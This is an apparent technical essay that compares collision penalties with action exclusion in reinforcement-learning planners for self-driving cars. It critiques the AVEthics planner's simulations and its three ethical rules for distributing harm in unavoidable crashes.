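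$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}} - r_{\max}$$

For a car approaching a pedestrian, they suggest that the time it takes to brake to a stop limits how far ahead the planner must look. In the road example, H is 2 and the bound is 3.7 per step, about eight times what is needed. When the rewards are known and the model is exact, a penalty that much larger than necessary does no harm.

A designer can also apply the penalty earlier. If entering B immediately incurs a penalty of p, the threshold is 3.8, however long the car then takes to crash. Massiani and colleagues therefore advise penalising the first state in a chain of unsafe states. But the designer must then know that B is unsafe, and would find that out by repeated removal.

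### A robot on a shelf and a satellite

Massiani and colleagues calculate the exact threshold for a robot on a shelf. The robot loses one point per unit of time while it drives along the shelf and nothing once it reaches the far end. If it drives over the near edge, it gains one point per unit of time as it falls, until it breaks. The reward is deliberately bad because it gives the robot an incentive to jump.

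Suppose rewards are discounted by a factor of about 2.7 per unit of time. With their settings for the shelf's length and the robot's speed, the penalty for breaking must then exceed 4.4 if the fall lasts one unit, 39 if it lasts three, and 295 if it lasts five.

Making the robot more patient can raise or lower the penalty it needs. If the fall lasts one unit, the threshold rises from 4.4 to 59 when the robot discounts five times as fast, and to 5.4 when it discounts ten times more slowly. A more patient robot gives more weight to the eventual breakage, but also to the points it loses on the way to the far end.

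Their second example is a simplified satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. They put its positions and speeds on a grid of 401 by 301 points and ran value iteration with γ = 0.6. With a reward of 1 at the target position and speed and 0 everywhere else, any penalty above zero was enough. They then rewarded the satellite for being near the target position at any speed. It could now earn reward while passing the target at high speed on its way out of range, and the penalty had to be 111. With a different reward, which subtracted 1 for high speed and a little for using the thruster, the penalty had to be 136.

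In general, the only rewards and costs that raise the threshold are rewards outside the safe set and costs inside it. A driving planner that assigns costs to lost time and hard braking has costs almost everywhere inside the safe set, so it can seldom rely on a small collision penalty.

### When every action carries some risk

All of this assumes that each action has only one possible outcome. Massiani and colleagues expect the result to hold under uncertain dynamics if the designer shrinks the safe set to the states from which the car can avoid a collision whatever disturbance occurs. If there are no such states, Massiani and colleagues expect penalties to harm the optimal policy and suggest limiting the risk of collision instead.

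With the faulty brakes from the previous section, braking at A beats keeping speed once the penalty exceeds about 4.24. A penalty of a million lowers the value of A to about −9,005 and changes nothing else, because no action at A has a risk below 1 in 100.

A finite penalty can still rank the risks, and its size sets how heavily the planner weighs them against the rest of the reward. If the car can also brake gently, it does so with a penalty between about 3.1 and 224, as does the planner with a threshold of 0.98. Above 224 it brakes hard, like the safety-first planner.

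Discounting also interferes with this ranking. Suppose one action has a 10 per cent chance of a crash now and another has a 20 per cent chance of a crash in ten steps. At γ = 0.9 their discounted risks are 0.10 and 0.07, so the planner prefers the second action, and a larger penalty strengthens that preference. A planner that maximised the undiscounted probability of safety above all else would choose the first action.

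Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, avoid the distortion by leaving out the discount. They prove that a large enough penalty then makes the optimal policy minimise the probability of ending in an unsafe state, whatever the other rewards. Their sufficient penalty is

$$(R_{\max} - R_{\min})\,\frac{D}{C}$$

or the size of the lowest ordinary reward, if that is larger. D is the longest expected time until a run ends. C, which they call controllability, measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of ending safely. It is small if two policies are almost equally safe. For the car with faulty brakes, if we leave out the option of accelerating at C, controllability is the difference between the two failure rates, 0.005. The formula gives 1,200, although without discounting about 202 would be enough.

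Thomas and colleagues sketch a discounted version that tolerates some risk. An action counts as safe if the car can keep its risk of ever crashing below p, and every other action must lead to a crash within H steps with probability at least q. Their formula works only if q × γ^H is greater than p. The probability q can exceed p if the model has a clear gap between safe and unsafe actions, for example if braking carries a 1 per cent risk of collision and keeping speed makes one certain. Thomas and colleagues wrongly remark that q can never exceed p, in which case the formula would never apply. Without a clear gap between safe and unsafe actions, the sketch gives no usable penalty.

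Penalties are also a poor way to achieve a target level of risk. Massiani and colleagues give an example with one safe and one harmful action, in which the best policy within the risk limit takes the harmful action 10 per cent of the time. The planner always takes the harmful action if the penalty is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, every mix of the two actions scores the same, so the planner may choose any of them.

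### Large penalties in learning

Besides the rarity of crashes, a large penalty creates a problem of scale for the learner. One neural network has to represent values near −5 for safe states and near −1,000,000 for unsafe states right next to them, and errors in one set of values affect the other. Massiani and colleagues acknowledge that their proof fails here, because it assumes that the values inside and outside the safe set are independent.

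In practice, large penalties can slow learning and make agents too cautious. Thomas and colleagues found that a larger penalty led to fewer violations but slower learning of the task, and Nangue Tasse and colleagues found longer training times on a small grid world with lava. *CSPO* (2026) attributes over-caution and noisy updates to large penalties. On *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark of simulated 3D games, two standard learners became so cautious under prohibitive penalties that they received almost no reward.

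*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) identifies one cause. When a learner lowers the probability of a forbidden action in states it has visited, the shared parameters of its network also lower that probability in unvisited states, where the action may be fine. A car penalised for accelerating towards obstacles could become less likely to accelerate on an empty road. Masking, which excludes forbidden actions from the learner's choices, avoids this because the learner never has to lower their probabilities.

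A penalty also discards information. *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy, 2026) calls penalties for invalid actions "fundamentally flawed" as a learning method, because the learner knows for certain that an action is forbidden but treats that fact as one more noisy reward. In the paper's setting, a single attempt shows for certain whether an action is allowed, so a sensible learner never repeats a known violation. That assumption suits a check against fixed design rules better than traffic, where an overtaking manoeuvre may succeed once and fail the next time.

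Many learning programs also add a bonus for choosing actions at random, known as *entropy regularisation*. In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) show that no finite penalty reproduces the constrained problem exactly when this bonus is used, because the policy gives every action some probability. If two actions differ in value by 5 and the weight on randomness is 1, the learner still takes the worse one about once in 150 times. A larger penalty brings the probability of unsafe actions as close to zero as the designer likes, and above a finite threshold the most likely action in each safe state is safe. A designer can therefore train with randomness and deploy only the most likely actions. But the penalty has to grow with the weight on randomness. In the paper's grid world with a cliff, a high enough weight overcame any fixed penalty.

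Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) tested penalties against a hard constraint in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*. A simulated vehicle had to stay within 1.8 metres of the centre of its lane while following a winding path that swung 2.5 metres to each side. The hard constraint was a final layer in the network that replaced each unsafe action with the nearest action after which a backup manoeuvre was sure to work. They trained each method ten times and ran 1,000 test drives after each training run.

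| Method | Drives without a violation | Typical sideways error |
|---|---|---|
| Low penalty | 1.8% | 0.53 m |
| High penalty | 100% | 1.11 m |
| Hard layer, learned backup | 100% | 0.53 m |
| Hard layer, hand-designed backup | 100% | 0.97 m |

The high penalty was as safe as the hard layer but followed the path with twice the error. Since the layer permits only some of the safe actions, an exact solution of the penalised problem should have followed the path at least as well as the layer did, so the gap probably comes from the learning rather than the objective. The result was similar for a quadrotor flying a loop under a ceiling. The high penalty kept 99.9 per cent of flights below the ceiling, and the worst violation was 4 millimetres, but the position error was again about twice that of the hard layer.

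Hard constraints don't guarantee good performance either. A second method with a hard safety filter also had no violations on the winding path, but its error was 1.75 metres, well above the error with the high penalty. In the quadrotor test, adding the layer only after training kept every flight safe but made tracking 41 to 45 per cent worse than training with it. Adding the layer this late is the same mistake as blocking forbidden actions only when the planner extracts its policy. The layer's guarantee also assumes that the vehicle's dynamics are deterministic and that the designer knows them exactly.

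### Where exclusion and penalty part

Exclusion and penalty give the same policy if outcomes are certain, the car starts in the safe set, the penalty is above the threshold, and the planner solves both problems exactly, using repeated removal for exclusion. If several policies tie for the best reward, the two planners may pick different ones. The policies can also differ if any of these conditions fails or if the rewards change. If a designer doubles all the rewards in the road example, the threshold doubles to 8.44, and a car with a penalty of 5 drives into the obstruction again. The admissible sets stay the same because repeated removal never uses the rewards.

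Whether a finite penalty is enough also depends on its form. A fixed penalty per collision can be enough because it jumps from zero to p on any contact. *CSPO* points out that a smooth penalty, such as the square of the violation, usually matches the constraint only as its weight goes to infinity. If the penalty is proportional to the square of the impact speed, for example, a touch at a tenth of walking pace is penalised a hundred times less than one at walking pace, so for any finite weight there may be a bump gentle enough to be worth the time it saves. Scaling the penalty by the severity of the crash is sensible for choosing between crashes, but designers who do this should also add a fixed penalty for any collision.

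Once the car is in an unsafe state, exclusion leaves the choice of action to a fallback rule. A single large penalty for all crashes makes the car delay the crash for as long as possible, because discounting reduces the weight of later penalties. At γ = 0.9, a penalty ten steps away counts for 35 per cent of the same penalty now. To make the car accept a gentle crash now over a violent one in ten steps, the designer has to make the penalty for the violent crash at least 2.9 times as large, leaving aside other rewards. With a smaller ratio, the car prefers the violent crash because of a discount factor that was not chosen for weighing crashes against each other.

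The main argument for penalties is that the safe set can be too complicated to compute. In *Approximate Dynamic Programming for Constrained Piecewise Affine Systems*, He, Shi and colleagues (2023) start from value iteration restricted to actions that keep the system in its feasible set. They then replace the restriction with penalties, because the feasible set can break up into many separate pieces and the number of regions the exact method must store grows exponentially with the size of the problem. They tested the penalised version on tasks including adaptive cruise control.

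Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, try to avoid both a fixed penalty and a precomputed safe set. Their learner estimates how safe its current policy is and caps the value of each action at that estimate, so extra reward cannot raise the value above the cap. The update is a contraction while the safety estimate is fixed. But the estimate depends on the policy, which can change abruptly after a tiny change in the values. Admissible sets that depend on the current values have the same problem. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues therefore let the safety estimate adapt much faster than the values. In their tests, violations were close to zero but did not disappear.

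*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends penalties while the system trains in simulation and a hard filter on its actions once it is in use. This seems right for a car, provided the filter is also active during at least the later part of training, because the quadrotor flew much worse when Yun and colleagues added their filter only at the end.

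## The French AVEthics planner: collisions removed in simulated driving

De Moura and colleagues built a planner that removes collision-causing actions from value iteration and tested it on a simulated car driving along a city street. The planner chooses actions by reward unless every action would cause a collision, in which case it uses an ethical rule.

The planner was part of AVEthics, a three-year project that the French National Research Agency funded with about €150,000 from September 2016. Its coordinator, Dogan, wrote in *Ethics policy for automated vehicles* (2016) that the project aimed to recommend an ethics policy for cars in dilemmas that society would accept. Philosophers, roboticists and social psychologists were to define the principles, model them numerically and find out whether people accepted them. The numerical work required a car that could also drive when there was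 no dilemma, and the MDP was used for this.

### States, actions and transitions

The planner decides how to follow a route that another system has already chosen. Its state consists of the five numbers mentioned at the start, which describe only the car. De Moura and colleagues predict the movements of other road users outside the MDP, and the planner uses these predictions when it calculates rewards. Leaving other road users out of the state keeps it small, but gives them no obvious way to react to the car. For example, the forecast has a pedestrian keep walking even if they would actually jump back from an accelerating car.

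Each of the 15 actions combines one of three accelerations (−c, 0 or c) with one of five steering rates (−40, −20, 0, 20 or 40 degrees per second) and lasts half a second. In the published dilemma runs, c is 1 metre per second squared.

Accelerating and braking always work as intended, but steering may not. The car follows the chosen steering rate with probability 0.8 and each of the two neighbouring rates with probability 0.1. At either end of the range there is only one neighbour, so the car follows the chosen rate with probability 0.9 and the neighbour with probability 0.1.

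The planner generates states from the car's present state instead of dividing the street into a grid. It applies all 15 actions using a simple model of the car's motion, applies them again to every resulting state, and continues for four steps, which gives a two-second forecast. The car carries out the first second of the plan, and the planner then calculates a new one.

Four rounds of Bellman updates are enough because no path is longer than four actions, but the number of states makes the computation difficult. If no two paths end in the same state, the fourth step alone has 15⁴ = 50,625 states.

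### Progress, traffic rules and proximity

The reward for a step has three parts. The first, for progress, depends on the car's distance from the planned route, the angle between its direction and the route, and its estimated time of arrival. If the car is standing still, a fixed penalty replaces these terms. The second part subtracts a penalty for speeding, driving in the opposite lane and driving on the pavement.

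The third part applies when another road user is about to enter a safety zone around the car. In front, the zone includes the car's braking distance, so anyone inside it may be too close for the car to avoid by braking in a straight line. The reward for proximity is

$$s_{\text{prox}} = c_{\text{st}} + w_v\,(\Delta v_{t+1} - \Delta v_t)$$

c_st is a fixed negative amount and w_v is a weight. Δv is the difference between the two speeds along the line between the car and the other road user, and is negative while they are getting closer. If the car slows its approach to a pedestrian from 4 metres per second to 3, Δv rises from −4 to −3 and the penalty shrinks by w_v. If it keeps approaching at 4, the bracket is zero and only c_st remains. Within the zone, the formula therefore rewards slowing the approach and does not depend on the remaining distance.

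De Moura and colleagues made the proximity costs about ten times as large as the traffic costs so that the planner would not risk a collision to obey a traffic rule. This ratio is roughly enough over four steps, because breaking one rule at every step adds only four traffic costs. But both are still penalties that the planner weighs against progress.

### Finding collisions and dilemmas

The planner needs only simple geometry to detect a collision. In their 2020 article on the same project, Evans and colleagues represent vehicles as rectangles and pedestrians as squares, and count any overlap as a collision. In de Moura and colleagues' simulations, the pedestrians' squares are 62.5 centimetres wide.

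A state is a dilemma if all 15 actions cause a collision. The two publications from 2020 define a dilemma slightly differently. De Moura and colleagues say that traffic violations alone never create one. Evans and colleagues call for ethical deliberation whenever every action violates at least one of the car's three duties, which are to protect its passengers, to protect other road users and to obey traffic rules. Suppose the car has crossed a solid line to get round a pedestrian and cannot return to its lane within half a second. By Evans and colleagues' definition, it is already in a dilemma, even if nobody is in danger. De Moura and colleagues' narrower definition seems better for a planner that removes only collisions.

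De Moura and colleagues also wanted the planner to detect collisions in advance. If every action in a future state causes a collision, they call that state critical and mark the state before it as critical too. They repeat this back to the present state, so that the ethical rule can take the later collision into account while the car still has time to respond.

This *backward projection* resembles the repeated removal described earlier, but it is unclear from the description whether a state is critical when any of its actions leads to a critical state or only when all of them do. In the small road example, keeping speed at A leads to B, where every action collides, and braking leads safely to C. A would be critical under the first rule but not the second.

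If one collision-causing action is enough to trigger the ethical rule, the rule takes over at A, where it would presumably select braking, which harms nobody. But on a busy street most states have at least one such action, so ethical rules would control much of the ordinary driving. De Moura and colleagues want these rules to apply "when, and only when" there is a dilemma.

If A is critical only when both its actions lead to critical states, then A is not critical, and ordinary planning continues there. Repeated removal would then delete keeping speed from A's actions, because it leads to B. The paper does not mention this deletion. Without it, only the value of B can keep the car from going to B.

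### Two accounts of the exclusion

De Moura and colleagues write that colliding actions "are discarded during the iteration" of the Bellman equation. This leaves state B with no actions, and they do not say what value it then receives. If B keeps a starting value of 0, the car drives into it, as the small road example showed.

*Automated Driving Without Ethics* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2023) describes the original planner differently. According to the paper, the planner removed colliding actions only when it chose the policy. The Bellman update still included these actions, with a fixed penalty that was the same whoever the car hit. B therefore has a value, which is minus the penalty for a collision.

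With this version, the choice at A depends on how large the cost is:

| Cost of a collision | Value of keeping speed at A | Value of braking at A | Choice at A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.9 | −3.9 | Keep speed |
| 3 | −3.7 | −4.8 | Keep speed |
| 5 | −5.5 | −4.8 | Brake |

At A, the car brakes only if the penalty is above about 4.22, just as it would if the planner used the penalty without excluding any actions. Removing colliding actions from the policy makes no difference there because neither action causes an immediate collision.

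A low cost also distorts the value of C. With a cost of 1, the Bellman update values C at −1 because accelerating into the obstruction is the lowest-cost action. But the planner forbids that action, and the permitted action is worth −2. Running ordinary value iteration and blocking forbidden actions only at the end produces the same error.

The 2023 account is probably correct. Four of the five original authors wrote it, and it fits a remark in the 2020 paper, where de Moura and colleagues blame one simulated crash on a "collision cost" that the planner had not detected. They would not have needed a cost if the planner had discarded colliding actions altogether. If the 2023 account is right, the AVEthics planner is a hybrid that penalizes collisions when looking ahead and excludes colliding actions only when choosing the next action.

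Neither publication gives the size of the penalty, so readers cannot check whether it was large enough. The penalty theorem does not help because steering in this model is uncertain.

The printed formulas do not settle this either. In the 2020 paper, the formula for extracting the policy omits the immediate reward and compares only the values of the next states. Taken literally, it would ignore a collision cost assigned to the current step, so colliding actions would have to be removed at this point. The omission is probably a slip, since Evans and colleagues print the usual formula in their 2020 article. The 2023 pseudocode also contains a slip, because it maximises a quantity that does not depend on the action.

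### What counts as a colliding action

The 2020 paper also leaves open a question about uncertain steering. Suppose that, at a given acceleration, the five steering rates lead to five paths, and pedestrians are standing on the second and fourth. A car that aims for the far-left path follows it with probability 0.9 and hits a pedestrian with probability 0.1. The probability of hitting a pedestrian is 0.2 if the car aims for the middle path and 0.8 if it aims for the second or fourth.

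If an action counts as colliding whenever a collision is possible, all five actions are colliding. If the same is true at the other two accelerations, the car is in a dilemma, even though some of its actions are 90 per cent safe. If an action counts as colliding only when its intended path leads to a collision, the planner removes two of the five and chooses among the rest by reward. It might then take the middle path because that is the quickest, although it has twice the risk of the outer ones.

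The Bellman equation in the paper suggests that only the intended path counts:

$$V_{t+1}(s_t) = \max_{a \in A}\Big[R(s_t,a,s_{t+1},e) + \gamma \sum_{s_{t+1}} P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t,a)\,V_t(s_{t+1})\Big]$$

Here e stands for the surroundings, including the predicted positions of other road users. The sum averages the later values over all possible next states, but the reward R is outside the sum and refers to a single next state. If that is the state the action is meant to reach, the planner checks for a collision only there. A designer using this planner would have to choose a rule for removing actions, such as the probability threshold described earlier, and the choice matters a great deal for a car whose steering goes wrong one time in five.

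### Driving without a dilemma

In the robot simulator Webots, De Moura and colleagues first tested whether the planner could drive without causing accidents or dilemmas itself. The car starts from rest in its own lane. After four seconds, two pedestrians about 20 and 23 metres from the car's starting point begin to cross the street at 1 metre per second. Another car approaches in the opposite lane at 10 metres per second, starting 100, 80 or 40 metres along the street.

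The first runs used the normal four-step forecast. De Moura and colleagues repeated some of them with a fifth step. They also tried a version in which the first pedestrian crosses diagonally, towards the car.

| Oncoming car starts at | First pedestrian | Four steps (2 seconds) | Five steps (2.5 seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | Straight across | Passes and returns to its lane | Not reported |
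| 80 m | Straight across | Hits the wall beyond the pavement | Passes and returns to its lane |
| 40 m | Straight across | Slows but keeps moving until the way is clear | Much the same |
| 100 m | Diagonal | Passes, much as before | Not reported |
| 40 m | Diagonal | Has an accident | Accelerates over the pavement and avoids an accident |

Even the successful run at 100 metres involved some luck, because the car pulled into the opposite lane before the planner's forecast reached the end of the manoeuvre. It did the same at 80 metres, but the oncoming car arrived sooner. By the time the forecast included the conflict, every remaining option led to a collision, and the car hit the wall.

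If the car is travelling at 4 metres per second, its speed in the later dilemma runs, the gap between it and the oncoming car shrinks by about 28 metres in the two seconds the planner looks ahead. The planner cannot predict a head-on collision with a car farther away than that. A fifth step extends this distance to about 35 metres. In the 80-metre run, that was enough for the planner to detect that the oncoming car would come too close, and it steered back into its lane as quickly as possible.

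The planner's real margin is less than two seconds, because it replans only after one second, and the state the car reaches by then has been checked for only one more second.

In the 40-metre runs, a human driver would probably stop and wait for the pedestrians. The planner slows the car but keeps it rolling, even with a five-step forecast. De Moura and colleagues explain that the forecast would have to be longer still to include the benefit of waiting. This fits the dimensions of the scene, in which the second pedestrian needs about 4.4 seconds to walk clear of the car's path, nearly twice the length of the five-step forecast. When the pedestrian is setting out, the forecast includes the penalty for standing still but ends before the road clears.

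In the diagonal pedestrian scenario, the car crashed when the planner forecast only four steps ahead. Four steps were enough to predict that one route would take the car onto the pavement, so the planner avoided it, but too few to predict that the alternative led to an accident. With a five-step forecast, the planner chose the pavement as the less harmful route.

### The horizon problem

In the 80-metre run, the planner may have followed its exclusion rule perfectly and still crashed, because the rule removes only actions that cause an immediate collision. A larger collision penalty would not have helped, because the planner can apply it only to collisions it predicts. Backward projection has the same limit, since it carries information back only from states within the forecast.

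Adding a fifth step to the forecast raised the total computing time from 60.1 to 802.4 seconds, a factor of about 13, which is close to the factor of 15 expected from the number of actions. At the same rate, a sixth step would take the total to about three hours. Even 60 seconds is too slow for an encounter that lasts a few seconds, so the setting that caused the crash was already impractical on the road.

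De Moura and colleagues therefore conclude that the forecast must be longer without the number of states growing exponentially. One suggestion is to follow only the most probable next states. This would save time, but it could leave out an unlikely sequence of events that leads to a crash.

They also suggest ending each forecast when a manoeuvre ends, instead of after a fixed number of steps, so that the car always starts and finishes in a low-risk state. This seems the more promising idea. If the final state is in the safe set, the forecast can be short, because the car can stay safe from there on. Before pulling out to overtake, the car would have to find a complete path back to its own lane. But "low-risk" would have to mean something close to safe. A car stopped in the opposite lane may be in no danger for the next two seconds but still be in the way of a lorry.

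In their 2020 article, Evans and colleagues discuss how far ahead a car should be obliged to look in a dilemma. They doubt that its moral responsibility extends much beyond the immediate future, especially if a longer forecast makes the planner too slow to react. They acknowledge, however, that a car that looks only a short way ahead may seem less ethical, and that its best action in one dilemma may lead to another. Once a dilemma has arisen, their method evaluates only a single step.

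That position is reasonable when a crash is half a second away, but it does not justify the crash at 80 metres. The car did not have to enter the opposite lane, and de Moura and colleagues themselves require that it not create critical situations. A car has more time before a manoeuvre than during an emergency, and it can always delay the manoeuvre until it has found a way to complete it.

Even a long forecast protects the car only if the model is right. To create a dilemma for their later tests, de Moura and colleagues moved the oncoming car abruptly within a single time step. The planner could not prepare for this because it had forecast a different position for that car.

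### Known positions, fixed actions and weak brakes

The planner is given everyone's exact position, whereas a real car has to estimate positions from cameras and other sensors, which may miss a pedestrian altogether. EDITE de Paris' *Governing Automated Vehicle Behavior*, the outline of de Moura's doctoral project, called for a system that would account for uncertainty in perception and learn from drivers' decisions, but the 2020 planner does neither.

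De Moura and colleagues set the reward weights by hand for this one street. Even on this street, the car makes a small, legal but unnecessary change of direction in the first runs, between about 5 and 15 metres along. Weights tuned to one scene also give little indication of how the car would behave in another.

The fixed actions cause problems at higher speeds. By the paper's formula for the car's motion, a car with its front wheels turned by 20 degrees changes direction in half a second by about 13 degrees at 4 metres per second, and by about 33 degrees at 10 metres per second. Ordinary tyres would probably skid in the faster turn, but the model leaves out skidding. De Moura and colleagues found that when the car went too fast, a single left turn could put it in a dilemma, and the planner steered right instead. They recommend adapting the actions, or the duration of each step, to the car's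 speed.

With braking of only 1 metre per second squared, as in the later runs, a car moving at 4 metres per second needs four seconds and 8 metres to stop. At the 7 metres per second squared assumed earlier for a car heading for a wall, it would need about 0.6 seconds and just over a metre. If the runs without a dilemma also used the weaker braking, the planner's forecast was too short to include a complete stop from that speed. Some of its dilemmas may therefore exist only because the action set contains no hard braking, since all 15 actions can lead to a collision even when a real car could have stopped.

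### Changes after 2020

In 2023 Evans and colleagues proposed a new reward for the planner but reported no new simulations. The original reward treated all collisions alike because the designers wanted to keep ethical judgements out of normal driving. The revised reward multiplies the penalties for proximity and collision by a weight that depends on the other road user. This weight is higher if that person's claim to safety is stronger than the passengers', and lower if it is weaker. The car is meant to keep a greater distance from people with stronger claims at all times, even when no collision threatens.

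Besides influencing whom the car hits in a dilemma, the new weights could make it enter one that it would otherwise avoid, depending on who is at risk. The chapter does not discuss this side effect. Suppose a collision normally has a cost of 5 in the small road example, so the car brakes at A. If the person at risk in B has a weight of 0.8, the cost falls to 4. Keeping speed is then worth −1 − 0.9 × 4 = −4.6, which is better than −4.8 for braking, so the car enters B. A designer can prevent this by making the lowest weighted cost large enough, or by deleting every action that leads to a critical state before applying any weights.

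Evans and colleagues also propose learning the weights from driving data instead of setting them by hand. They would first fit the ethical weights on specially chosen dilemmas, then alternate between fitting the rest and refitting the ethical ones, so that the other weights do not cancel them out. This would address the problem of tuning to a single street, but not the short horizon.

One idea that Evans and colleagues take from De Moura's 2021 doctoral thesis is that a car in a dilemma should not endanger people who had no part in creating the dilemma. For example, they suggest banning the car from the pavement in all situations. This would rule out the escape over the pavement that the five-step planner found in the diagonal run. The car would have to find another way out on the road or brake earlier, which again requires it to detect the danger sooner.

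## The ethical rules that choose when every action collides

In a dilemma state, the AVEthics planner needs an ethical rule because its driving reward does not distinguish between crashes. Evans and colleagues describe a fixed collision penalty that replaces the reward's terms for progress, traffic rules and proximity. If all 15 actions are certain to cause a collision, they score the same, and the program takes the first in its list. If the other terms were restored, the planner would choose the crash that keeps the car closest to its route.

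*Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (Goodall, 2014) had already separated ordinary driving from unavoidable crashes in this way. As long as the car can avoid a crash, it takes the safest path. Once it can't, it follows a moral choice about how to crash that a programmer made months or years earlier. Goodall's simple formula for scoring a path multiplies the severity of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Severity is the hardest part morally, because death, injury and property damage have to be measured on one scale. The AVEthics planner avoids part of this problem by counting only injuries to people.

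### Measuring harm

De Moura and colleagues measure the harm to a road user k by how much the collision changes that road user's velocity:

$$h^k = c^k_{\text{vul}}\,\lVert v_f - v_i^k \rVert$$

Here v_i is the velocity just before the collision, v_f is the velocity just after it, and c_vul is a constant for physical vulnerability. For two vehicles, the formula assumes that they stick together, so v_f follows from the conservation of momentum. The simulated self-driving car weighs 2,185 kilograms with one occupant, and the oncoming car weighs 1,145 kilograms. If the heavy car is moving at 4 metres per second and the light car at 10 when they collide head-on, the wreck moves at 0.8 metres per second in the light car's direction. The heavy car's velocity changes by 4.8 metres per second and the light car's by 9.2, so the people in the light car suffer nearly twice the harm.

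A pedestrian hit by the car takes on the car's velocity. The car doesn't slow down, so the harm to its passengers is zero. In a crash with a wall, the passengers' velocity changes by the full speed of impact, and harm to the wall is not counted.

Because the steering may slip to a neighbouring path, the planner averages harm over the possible next states. This gives the *expected harm* of an action to each road user:

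$$h^k_{\exp}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,h^k(s,a,s')$$

The vulnerability constant should make a given change of velocity count for more for a pedestrian than for a belted passenger, but in practice it hardly does. De Moura and colleagues set it to 1 for everyone because their simulated speeds were too low to show up in fatality statistics. In their 2020 article, Evans and colleagues use 1/(1 − P), where P is the probability of at least one serious injury. Their published harms imply a constant of about 1.11 both for a pedestrian struck at 14.1 metres per second (about 50 kilometres per hour) and for passengers who hit a wall at 14.2 metres per second. On this measure the pedestrian is slightly better off than the passengers, even though the passengers have seat belts and bodywork to protect them.

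*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) starts from the same change of velocity but converts it into a probability of serious injury. It uses S-shaped curves fitted to American crash data, one for people in vehicles and another for unprotected road users. This is a better basis for comparing harm to different people. With a constant of 1, the AVEthics measure treats two people whose velocity changes by 5 metres per second as equivalent to one person whose velocity changes by 10, even if neither of the two would be seriously hurt.

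### Three rules for distributing harm

De Moura and colleagues propose three rules and don't recommend any one of them. The *utilitarian* rule, after John Stuart Mill, minimises the total expected harm:

$$a = \arg\min_a \sum_i h^i_{\exp}(a)$$

The *contractarian* rule, after John Rawls, has two steps. It first finds the action a_int that spreads expected harm most evenly, which is the one with the smallest standard deviation σ across road users:

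$$a_{\text{int}} = \arg\min_a\,\sigma\big(h_{\exp}(a)\big)$$

It then reduces the harm to the worst-off person i as far as possible without leaving anyone else worse off than under a_int:

$$\min_a h^i_{\exp}(a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad h^j_{\exp}(a) \le h^j_{\exp}(a_{\text{int}}) \ \text{ for all } j \ne i$$

The *egalitarian* rule, after the philosopher John Broome, is meant to limit both total harm and inequality. It multiplies each person's expected harm by a variance term before adding up:

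$$a = \arg\min_a \sum_i \text{var}^i(a)\,h^i_{\exp}(a)$$

The published results fit this formula if the variance term is the squared difference between that person's expected harm and the average for the action.

Suppose one action harms two people by 5 each, and another harms them by 1 and 4. The second is better for both. The utilitarian rule selects it because the total harm is 5 instead of 10. The contractarian rule starts with the first action, which harms both people equally, and switches to the other in its second step. The egalitarian rule selects the action with the lower score. It gives the first action a score of zero, because nobody differs from the average, and the second a score of 11.25. It therefore selects the first action, which harms both people more, a result philosophers call *levelling down*.

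None of the rules depends on how many people are in a vehicle. A full bus and a single pedestrian each count as one road user.

### The dilemma with two pedestrians

In the simulated dilemma, the car is travelling at 4 metres per second and has pulled into the opposite lane to avoid the two pedestrians when the oncoming car appears directly ahead. The car can hit the oncoming car, the pedestrians or the barriers beyond the pavement.

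Under all three rules, the car steers away from the oncoming car as sharply as it can and hits a pedestrian. The rules differ in what they do with the speed:

| Rule | Choice of speed | Expected harm to own car | To first pedestrian | To oncoming car | To second pedestrian | Speed when it hits a pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractarian | Keep | 0.38 | 4.38 | 0.73 | 4.00 | 4 m/s |
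| Utilitarian | Brake | 0.36 | 3.90 | 0.69 | 0 | 3.1 m/s |
| Egalitarian | Accelerate | 0.43 | 4.91 | 0.82 | 4.60 | 4.5 m/s |

The utilitarian result follows from comparing the expected total harm of each action. With probability 0.9, the car follows the intended path and hits the first pedestrian, who suffers a harm of 4.33. With probability 0.1, it slips to the next path and hits the oncoming car, causing a combined harm of 10.58 to the two vehicles. The expected total is 3.90 + 1.06 = 4.96. The other braking actions mostly lead to the head-on crash and have expected totals of about 10 or more.

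That choice depends heavily on setting the vulnerability constant to 1 for everyone. If harm to a pedestrian counted about 2.4 times as much, the car would instead brake and hit the oncoming car. That seems better at these speeds, with everyone in both cars wearing a seat belt.

The table appears to show three ethical theories giving different answers to the same question. But de Moura and colleagues publish a separate table of harms for each rule, and the tables disagree even about the same action. For braking with the sharpest turn away from the oncoming car, they give:

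| Results for | Own car | First pedestrian | Oncoming car | Second pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractarian rule | 3.64 | 0 | 6.94 | 0 |
| Utilitarian rule | 0.36 | 3.90 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Egalitarian rule | 3.77 | 3.34 | 7.20 | 0 |

Expected harm depends on where everyone is and how fast they are moving, not on which rule the car will apply afterwards. De Moura and colleagues write that the car was in the same state in all three tests, but this action is certain to hit the oncoming car in the first row and has only a 10 per cent chance of doing so in the second. The positions or speeds must have differed between the runs, so the different impact speeds can't be attributed to the ethical rules alone.

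A fairer test is to apply all three rules to each set of harms. Using only the actions that the tables list, the rules agree in the first two cases. They differ only in the third, where the utilitarian and contractarian rules would keep the speed constant and the egalitarian rule accelerates:

| Action in the third case | Own car | First pedestrian | Oncoming car | Second pedestrian | Total harm | Standard deviation | Egalitarian cost |
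|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0.385 | 4.69 | 0.735 | 0 | 5.81 | 1.89 | 50.0 |
| Accelerate | 0.431 | 4.91 | 0.824 | 4.60 | 10.77 | 2.07 | 46.1 |

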